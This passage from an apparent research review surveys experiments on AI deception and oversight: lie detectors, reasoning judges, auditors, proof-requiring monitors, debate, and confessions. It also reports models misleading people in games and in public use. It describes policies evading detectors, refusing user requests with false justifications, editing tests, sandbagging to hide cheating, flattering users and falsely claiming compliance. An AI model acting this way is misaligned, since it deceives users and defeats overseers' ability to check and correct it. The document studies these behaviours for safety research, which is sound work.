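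The experiment used a formula in place of human raters, and the detector was applied to the same kind of examples it had been trained on, so the exact detection rates at which policies became honest will probably differ in other settings. Results for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

### What a detector saves

Cundy and Gleave show why a developer would want the detector by comparing it with random checks. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and a detector trained on 300 known lies catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. Finding the 300 lies takes 3,000 expensive reviews, and reviewing everything the detector flags takes another 15,000. The average reward for a lie is then −0.4. If the developer spends the same 18,000 reviews on random answers, raters see only 15% of the lies, and training still rewards lying, with an average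 reward of 1.55 per lie. (The paper's figure is 1.475, but its formula gives 1.55.)

This saving lasts only while the policy keeps telling the same lies. Once the policy has learned lies that the detector never flags, only random review of unflagged answers can catch them. By the threshold formula, raters would have to review more than a third of those answers, about as many as they would need without any detector. With a harsher penalty of −8 for a caught lie, reviewing just over a tenth would be enough.

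An even cheaper scheme penalizes every flagged answer without any expensive review, which would save 48,600 reviews in a typical set-up. Early results were similar to the main ones at moderate detection rates, but lying became more common again once the detector caught more than 90% of lies. A detector that sensitive also flags many honest answers, and Cundy and Gleave think those false alarms may have given the reward model more information about how the detector worked.

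A developer who suspects that a policy has learned to evade its detector may be able to catch it with a stricter cut-off than the one used in training. One policy lied 93% of the time, and almost all its answers scored below the training cut-off, yet many still looked much more suspicious than honest answers did. A stricter cut-off would have caught those answers but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to detect this kind of evasion.

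### Judges that reason before they score

Cundy and Gleave's detector was a small classifier, and a more capable checker might miss less. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this with language models that score other models' answers. They had a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, score a large set of answers from 0 to 9, then trained smaller judges to predict those scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained policies to score well with each small judge and tracked how the strong model scored the policies' answers.

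| Small judge used in training | Agreement with the strong judge on ordinary answers (100 is perfect) | Strong judge's marks as training went on |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 88 | Eventually fell |
| The same, with marking criteria for each request | 90 | Eventually fell |
| 4 billion parameters, reasons, learned from marks only | 85 | Eventually fell |
| 4 billion parameters, reasons, learned from the strong judge's reasoning | 86 | Kept rising |

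The judges agreed with the strong judge on ordinary answers at nearly the same rate, and this agreement didn't predict which judge would remain reliable in training. As with the lie detector, this is because training soon moves the policy towards unusual answers, and a judge's average accuracy is weak evidence of how well it judges those.

The policy in the last row got high scores from a judge much stronger than the one used in training, but it did so with deceptive answers. Liu and colleagues read more than a hundred answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy and found that it consistently refused to do what the user asked and justified the refusal with false claims. The strong judge accepted these claims even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern. GPT-4.1 was also fooled when it judged a public creative writing test. It preferred the small model's answers to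 those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the model above several leading systems of 2025.

A person who had asked for a 350-word essay would immediately notice that there was no essay. Developers often use a second, stronger model to check whether a policy has learned to exploit the first judge, and here the worst policy would have passed that check. Its scores from the strong judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, as the replicator equation predicts for a rare behaviour with a large advantage.

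### Solvers and auditors trained together

A checker that keeps learning can, in principle, fix each weakness after the policy finds it. Agarwal and colleagues tested their solver and auditor on programming tasks, using copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for both. The solver writes a program or declines to answer. The auditor sees the program and either writes one test meant to expose a bug or declines. Hidden tests determine whether the program works. After each round of training, a controller chooses one of eight reward tables for the next round, favouring those that have recently led to good outcomes.

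Wrong programs fell from 62% of all answers to 29% over 80 rounds. In the three main comparison runs, which used fixed rewards, the share stayed at about 60%. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance could explain some of the difference.

The reward tables go a long way towards explaining these results. In one of the comparison runs, a working program earned 1, a failing program earned −1 if the auditor caught it, and an uncaught failure earned 0.1, the same as declining. A solver with probability p of success then does better to attempt a task when

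0.9p > 1.1c(1 − p),

where c is the auditor's chance of catching a failure. If c is 50%, the solver should decline any task on which its chance is below 38%. If c is zero, it should attempt everything. In this run the auditor declined to test programs 99.7% of the time when the researchers examined it midway, so the solver had nothing to fear from a bad guess. In another comparison run, every outcome except a working program earned zero, so guessing never did worse than declining.

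The run with the controller had more favourable rewards. The controller used each of the eight tables between 8 and 11 times. Averaged over the run, declining earned about 0.17 and an uncaught failure about 0.02, so admitting a likely failure earned more even when nobody was checking. None of the comparison runs simply rotated the same eight tables, so the experiment can't show whether the controller's choices mattered or whether the mix of rewards would have worked without them.

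Most of the improvement came from declining to answer. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to attempt every task, 58% of its programs failed, only slightly better than the 62% at the start. On the tasks it would otherwise have declined, 86% failed. The solver had learned to recognize many of the tasks it couldn't solve, and a developer would want an honest sender to admit this.

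On 400 new and harder problems, the trained solver gave wrong programs for 57% of tasks, compared with 84% for the solver from the better of two fixed-reward runs tested there. It also declined far more often and solved fewer problems than that solver. By the researchers' own measure of value, it did worse than the untrained model. When forced to attempt every task, it failed on 99% of those it had declined, but also on 85% of all tasks, so declining was usually right whatever the reason for it. In a further run without an auditor, a reward of 0.1 for declining led the solver to decline nearly every task.

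### A monitor that has to prove its case

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), evaluators see only the final result of an agent's work, while a monitor reads the full record of what the agent did and either accuses it of deception or clears it. A separate verifier, which doesn't change during training, decides whether the accusation is justified. The monitor is rewarded for justified accusations and penalized for false ones, and the agent receives a penalty of λ times the verifier's score.

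The main condition for honesty is that, for every deceptive policy,

λ × expected verified score > extra overrating,

where a policy's overrating is its apparent return minus its true return, and the extra is measured against the best honest policy. Suppose an agent that copies answers from a forbidden source always gets full marks of 1, and an honest agent averages 0.5. Cheating gains 0.5. If the monitor and verifier expose a share d of the cheating and score each case at 1, cheating stops paying when λd is above 0.5. This is the solver and auditor's threshold again. The condition in the theorem is stricter. If the copied answers have no true value, it requires λd to be above 1, because it doesn't count the true value that the cheating agent fails to produce.

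Li and colleagues write that when task rewards lie between 0 and 1, any λ above 1 is enough. That holds only if the monitor exposes every case. If it exposes half of them, λ must be above 2 to offset a gain of 1.

A second theorem allows for mistakes by the verifier. An ideal verifier scores a justified accusation c, a correct all-clear 0, and anything else −c. If the actual verifier's scores are off by less than c/2, the monitor still does best by telling the truth, because errors that small can't reverse the order of two scores that differ by c. The penalties must also remain large enough after allowing for the errors.

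In the experiments, agents began with habits of deception that they had learned by training for task success alone. These are results for the largest agent, Qwen3-8B:

| Monitor used in training | Role-play answers judged deceptive | Searches that used a forbidden source | Searches that succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed, gives a verdict only | 80% | 37% | 35% |
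| Fixed, must prove its accusations | 97% | 25% | 38% |
| Trained, must prove its accusations | 7% | 0% | 47% |
| Trained, but a weaker model | 6% | 0% | 48% |

The third and fourth rows differ only in whether the monitor learned. With a fixed monitor, deception often fell at first and then rose sharply, as we would expect from the reweighting example. The outcomes were also erratic. After the smaller Qwen3-4B agent trained with a fixed monitor that had to prove its accusations, only 22% of its role-play answers were deceptive, but it used the forbidden source in 97% of searches. We would expect this if the outcome depends on whether training happens to find a lie that the monitor misses. The role-play figures vary widely between samples, so the search results are stronger evidence.

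Li and colleagues also deliberately weakened the verifier. Normally, a monitor must quote the suspicious behaviour and the evidence, and a simple text search rejects invented quotations. Without that search, the verifier approved about half of the unjustified accusations, and the agent went back to using the forbidden source almost every time. The agent did the same when the verifier decided without reasoning first and rejected 87% of justified accusations. In all four set-ups whose estimated error was below c/2, the agent almost completely stopped cheating. This matches the theorem well, though the theorem limits the error in every case and the researchers measured averages.

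The method works only if the record contains evidence that a monitor can quote. The record will include the step where an agent opened a forbidden source, but it won't show that a program fails on dates before 1970 if nobody has run the program on such a date.

### Solutions that are easier to check

Another way to raise the detection rate is to make outputs easier to check, which takes deliberate effort. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether solutions were correct. Wen and colleagues had found that training on correctness produced fewer misleading answers, but rewarding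 correctness alone does not reward clarity.

Kirchner's team then used a game between a large prover and a small verifier. In each round, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trains in two roles. It is rewarded most for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role, and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. The next verifier trains on solutions from all the earlier provers, so it learns from the tricks that fooled earlier verifiers. The supporting theorem assumes that the verifier commits to a rule before the prover responds, which is the kind of commitment that made random audits effective.

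Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. People also became better and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the provers had trained only against the small verifier. As a by-product, the training made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people. They became worse at judging its solutions in a pilot study, which Kirchner and colleagues warn had design flaws.

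The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, perhaps because such a small verifier can't check the solutions at all. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust, possibly because a prover can predict the mistakes of a model very similar to itself.

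Making solutions easier to check lowered accuracy, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, against about 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. With much smaller models than Kirchner and colleagues used, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, while their version of the older method reached 22.3%. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

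Both methods require an answer key during training. They suit a developer who has many problems with known answers and hopes the model will go on to write checkable solutions to problems whose answers aren't known.

### Paying an opponent to find the lie

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a rival checks a model's output. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. Two language models that had read the story argued for different answers, and a program marked which of their quotations were genuine. For comparison, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half of the time.

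| What the judge had | Correct answers, human judges | Correct answers, language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model standing in for the judge rated highest. This made language-model judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, much as evaluators became less accurate in the earlier training experiments. Judges that heard from two debaters became more accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent.

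In the inspection game, an auditor has less reason to check when lies become rare. A debater always has a reason to expose the other side, and in this set-up one side is always wrong. The judge's job is also easier, since comparing two arguments about a quotation takes less work than reading the story. But these debaters were not trained, and choosing the best of 16 arguments applies only mild optimization pressure compared with a long run of reinforcement learning.

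Later researchers did train debaters, with mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. Under ordinary training, accuracy eventually collapsed while the policy kept exploiting the judge. With debate, the opponent limited rewards and accuracy held up, though it levelled off below the accuracy reached by training on known answers. The researchers could verify the answers to all the tasks, so the result may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody knows.

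*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but also taught debaters to exploit the judge. Its own main finding is that people correct their judgements through debate but weaker AI models don't. This is a problem for training, which needs far more judgements than people can supply. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about weak AI judges. It cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen model grew stronger.

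### Separate rewards for confession

A developer can also reduce how much a model gains from hiding a failure. Li and colleagues mention one such method, confessions, from 2025 work by Joglekar and colleagues. The model gives its answer and then reports on its own conduct, and the developer rewards the report separately from the answer.

The threshold formula suggests why this might work. In the coding example, warning about a failing program lowers the score by 0.3. Suppose instead that the answer keeps its full score whatever the confession reveals, and that a judge scores the confession only for accuracy. An undetected false confession then scores no higher than a true one, so G is zero. Any chance of catching a false confession gives true confessions a higher average score, as long as the judge rejects true ones less often. Rad and colleagues found a similarly weak requirement for automatic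 checkers of code, for the same reason.

The answer would still present the broken program as finished, so a user who never saw the confession would be no better off. Li and colleagues object that the method also depends on the model recognizing its own defects and disclosing them. It can't reveal a bug the model doesn't know about. Because the same network writes both the answer and the confession, rewarding concealment in one could encourage it in the other.

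## What finished models do in communication games and in public use

Researchers running a training experiment can compare a policy with the model it started from, but outsiders studying a commercial model usually can't. A commercial model has learned from human text, written examples of good answers, ratings, and tasks that a program can mark, and its developer seldom releases the intermediate versions. If the finished model misleads people, any of these kinds of training could be the reason. Outsiders can still vary the situation and check whether false output becomes more common when it would bring an advantage. If it does, simple error is a poor explanation, but approval training is only one of the remaining possibilities.

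### Advisers that exaggerate

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as the sender in Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game. Four were ordinary chat models, such as GPT-4o, and four reason before answering, such as GPT-5.5. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and was told its bias, meaning how far above that number the receiver's action should be under the sender's assigned goal. It then wrote one short message.

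The models sent precise messages, although in theory a biased sender can only send rough ones. The table shows how much a receiver who knows the sender's habits could learn about the number, where 1 is everything and 0 is nothing.

| Sender's bias | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
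| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

(The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.)

The messages were precise but not literally true. The models typically added their bias to the number they had seen, so with a bias of 0.12, they reported a true value of 0.50 as 0.62. With no bias, they reported the number exactly. Some of Cai and Wang's human senders did the same, claiming the number they wanted the receiver to choose.

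A receiver who believed such a message would do exactly what the sender wanted. The receiver in this study was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages, and it learned to subtract the bias, so exaggerating gained the sender nothing. But with a bias of 0.12, the sender still loses less by exaggerating and being corrected (0.12², or about 0.014) than by saying only whether the number is above or below 0.26, as in the most informative equilibrium (about 0.050 on average). Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do where vagueness benefits the sender.

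Some of the models were able to be vague in the way theory describes, but none adopted this strategy unless the prompt gave the number of intervals in the equilibrium. With that hint, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the ordinary models almost never did.

It is also unclear whether a message such as "0.62" is a lie. Most messages were bare numbers, which a receiver could read as a claim about the true value or as a suggestion about what to choose. At the smallest bias, 99.5% of reports were almost exactly the true number plus the bias, even though a third of the prompts stressed honesty. Either the numbers served as suggestions, or the models showed none of the aversion to lying that Gneezy found in people. The study cannot show whether approval training produced this behaviour, because it tested no model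 from before such training.

### False messages that can pay

Deception is easier to judge when a message is about the sender's own choice. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025), each of 18 models chose one of two options and then sent a message about its choice, in its own words, to another player, who chose last. No prompt asked the models to deceive.

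In the main version, the model played matching pennies, which it can win if its opponent misjudges its choice. In one comparison, every outcome was worth zero points, so a false message couldn't gain anything. In another, the opponent chose before the message arrived. Each model played each version 144 times.

Every model misstated its choice in at least some versions. Eleven of the 18 did so significantly more often in matching pennies than when all payoffs were zero. The same 11 also did so more often when the message could still influence the other player. After correction for multiple comparisons, the effect of the payoffs remained significant in only four models. Some models therefore sent more false messages when payoffs were at stake, which is consistent with strategic behaviour, but false messages also appeared where they couldn't achieve anything.

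Even in matching pennies, no model misstated its choice much more than half the time. A higher rate wouldn't have helped against an experienced opponent, who could assume the opposite of every message. At 50%, a message carries no information, as theory predicts for players with opposed interests.

In two pairs of closely related models, the reasoning model misstated its choice in matching pennies far more often than its counterpart. One pair was Mistral Small and Magistral Small, a version of it with further training for reasoning. The other was the ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen 3 30B. Developers commonly train reasoning on problems that a program can mark, so if that training is responsible for the difference, human approval may have little to do with it. Taylor and Bergen stress that this evidence is only correlational, and reasoning models also tend to have more training overall.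 A reminder that lying is morally wrong reduced false messages in eight models and eliminated them in GPT-4 Turbo.

### Promises the models never made

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines who gains or loses when a model breaks a promise. The study put nine models into six well-known games with groups of three to five players. In one game, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. In a group of five, a player who promises all five tokens and then keeps them gains 3.5 tokens, while the other four lose 1.5 each.

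Across all the games, the models broke 56.6% of their promises. The rates ranged from 29% for the smaller of two Qwen models to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Effect of breaking the promise | How often models did it when they could |
|---|---|
| Helps the model, doesn't harm the group | 72.9% |
| Helps the model, harms the group | 38.4% |
| Doesn't help the model, helps the group | 27.7% |
| Helps neither | 19.3% |

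Profitable deviations were more common than unprofitable ones, so payoffs mattered. It is less clear whether the models held back to protect the group, because the first two rows come largely from different games. In the token game, for example, a player cannot gain without harming others. Some of the unprofitable deviations look like mistakes, such as going to a bar when the other players' announcements showed it would be overcrowded.

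The larger problem is that the models hadn't made these promises. To give every model the same opportunities, Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements and told each model what it had "publicly announced". They also instructed it in the prompt to maximise its payout, so a model that broke the promise was obeying that instruction and ignoring a statement someone else had written for it. This shows little regard for announcements, but it doesn't show that the model would send a false one for gain.

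The study used GPT-5.1 to rate the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the majority of this reasoning showed little or no awareness that the action differed from the announcement. That fits simple payoff maximisation better than planned deceit, although models can act on considerations that they don't write down. The study offers no evidence that approval training caused this behaviour, and the instruction to maximise the payout could explain much of it.

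### Whose preferences a model follows

A model may behave honestly only because it expects a reward for it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at several stages of a single training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run used reinforcement learning to train capabilities and included no safety training.

Telling a model in the prompt what its grader rewards isn't a reliable test, because the model may recognise the test and behave accordingly. Højmark and colleagues instead briefly trained each stage further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. For one copy of the model, these documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. A second copy got documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents covered only these preferences,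 not how a model behaves, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its programming task only by using it.

| Stage of training | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

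The late model's behaviour depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. Without any of these documents, it also broke most of its promises, but it kept nearly all of them after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. A developer who tested such a model in a setting that looked like an honesty test could easily conclude that it was trustworthy.

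To test whether later stages were simply better at absorbing documents, Højmark and colleagues also used preferences unrelated to honesty, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over four stages and an average of 14 tests, the models increasingly followed the grader when it disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices changed much less when two of those other parties disagreed with each other. Better absorption should have affected both kinds of conflict.

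This is stronger evidence of strategic behaviour than written reasoning alone, because it compares what the model does under two different beliefs. The written reasoning sometimes supported this interpretation too. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late model recalled that the leadership wanted honesty, but it expected the grader to fail an honest answer. It decided to make the promise and break it, and described this as "explicit deception".

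The study comes close to showing that reinforcement learning caused the change, since the early and late models come from the same run. But it covers only one run, with no second run under a different reward for comparison. The grader in the documents was an automated program that marks code, not a person giving approval. Training on human ratings might teach a model to follow raters in the same way, but this experiment doesn't test that.

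Results from two models trained by another organisation, Redwood Research, add some support. The models were trained to pass programming tests, and both learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. Here, too, the reward came from a program. On one question of coding style, swapping the grader's preference with another party's shifted the choices of the original gpt-oss-120b towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points after the training. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

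A model that considers its grader may also change its behaviour if it expects to be checked. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then hid the cheating by deliberately submitting a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### The GPT-4o update

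The best-known public case involves ordinary users rather than automated graders. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

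In a fuller account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had previously kept sycophancy in check.

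A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose flattery loses 0.3 under the main signal and gains 0.5 under the thumbs ratings. If the thumbs ratings make up 30% of the total reward, flattery loses 0.06 on average. If they make up 45%, it gains 0.06, so the combined reward favors flattery even though neither signal has changed.

This case provides the most direct evidence from public use against approval training, because OpenAI itself named user feedback as a likely contributor. It also resembles the experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which models trained on simulated users' ratings learned to please them. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and thought each of the changes may have contributed. Its account describes no test that removed only the thumbs ratings, so user feedback remains one of several explanations, though a well-supported one.

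The update also did well on standard tests before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to release it. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied partly on the same kind of rating as the new reward. Similarly, people in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues rated misleading and helpful chatbots about equally immediately after the conversation.

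### Why users reward agreement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how strongly people prefer a model that takes their side. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Voters had decided that the writers of these posts were in the wrong, but the models sided with the writers 51% of the time.

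The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a version that affirmed their actions, and others got one that didn't. People who talked to the sycophantic version were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. But they also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

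Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title reported a 9% difference in rated quality, in the live conversations and in an experiment where people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. A difference this size would be easy to miss in a single rating, but training can detect it over many conversations. According to the covariance account of sycophancy, training on these ratings would make agreement more common.

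Cheng and colleagues therefore show that a reward for sycophancy exists, but not that it produced the sycophancy in the 11 models, because they didn't compare versions trained with and without such ratings. The models seem unlikely to have become sycophantic just by imitating human advice, since the human advisers in the comparison agreed much less often. But those advisers were professional columnists and writers of popular Reddit replies, who may be blunter than the people whose writing a model mostly learns from.

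The experiments also don't show whether paid annotators would reward agreement as much as the participants did. Every participant judged the advice as a party to the conflict, real or imagined. An annotator reading about a stranger's quarrel has less reason to want the stranger to be right. If annotators do value agreement less, developers could reduce the problem by relying more on their ratings and less on users' ratings.

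### Competing for votes

Users' preferences also affect which models developers release and promote. Chatbot Arena, the website whose data Wen and colleagues used for one of their reward models, ranks models by asking visitors to choose between answers from two unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

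Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even when all the versions are equally good. If random error gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. When the versions do differ, the choice favours whatever voters like. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models, and it can move a product towards what the public approves of without further training.

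Companies can also train on the votes. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same kind of requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Companies with more models on the site collect more of this data. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data.

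The Meta Llama 4 model that ranked near the top of the leaderboard in April 2025 was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one Meta had released for download. Singh and colleagues note that the site didn't guarantee that ranked and released models would match. Most of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they say their experience of submitting models prompted the study. This gives them a stake in the criticism, though they also ran their own private tests to measure the advantage.

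The experiment by Singh and colleagues shows that training on preference data can cause a large rise in measured preference. It doesn't show that votes made the models less truthful, because the researchers measured rankings and win rates, and a model may win more votes because it has learned to handle common requests well. To find out whether misleading answers account for any of the rise, someone would have to check the winning answers against the facts.

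### Claims about work done

Models increasingly carry out long tasks and then report on them, often to people who see only the report. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared such claims with logs of what the models had done. In the main experiment, six models were told to check 50 files by opening each one individually, but they also had a tool that could process all the files at once. Under the default wording, they complied in none of 60 sessions, even though they usually agreed to the procedure. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, agreed in all ten of its sessions but took the shortcut every time.

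This result depends heavily on the prompt's wording. When the prompt said not to read the files as a batch, four of the six models complied in 90% to 100% of sessions, while Llama 3.3 complied in 10% and GPT-4o still never did. A single correction during the session also fixed the problem in all 30 cases tested. Many of the failures therefore look more like default behaviour than a determined effort to mislead. The user still received a false promise, however, and could hardly tell from the reply alone. When nine people read only the models' text, their majority vote did not identify any of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied.

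Shin blames RLHF, arguing that raters reward text without seeing what the model did. The paper also offers a theorem meant to show that the gap is inevitable. The theorem shows that if the reward ignores conduct, a policy with the highest possible reward can still serve the user worse than another policy with the same reward. Since the reward favours neither policy, something else in training, such as a limit on time or length, would have to favour the shortcut to push a model towards false promises.

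On other tasks, models recorded reasons for their decisions, as instructed, in 97% of sessions, but followed a required order for hiding personal data in only 4%. Shin argues that raters like to see reasons and never notice the order. This pattern is consistent with approval training, but Shin didn't measure what raters reward or test the models before RLHF. Taking away the batch tool raised compliance on the file task from zero to 75%, which suggests that the models' tools also affected compliance.
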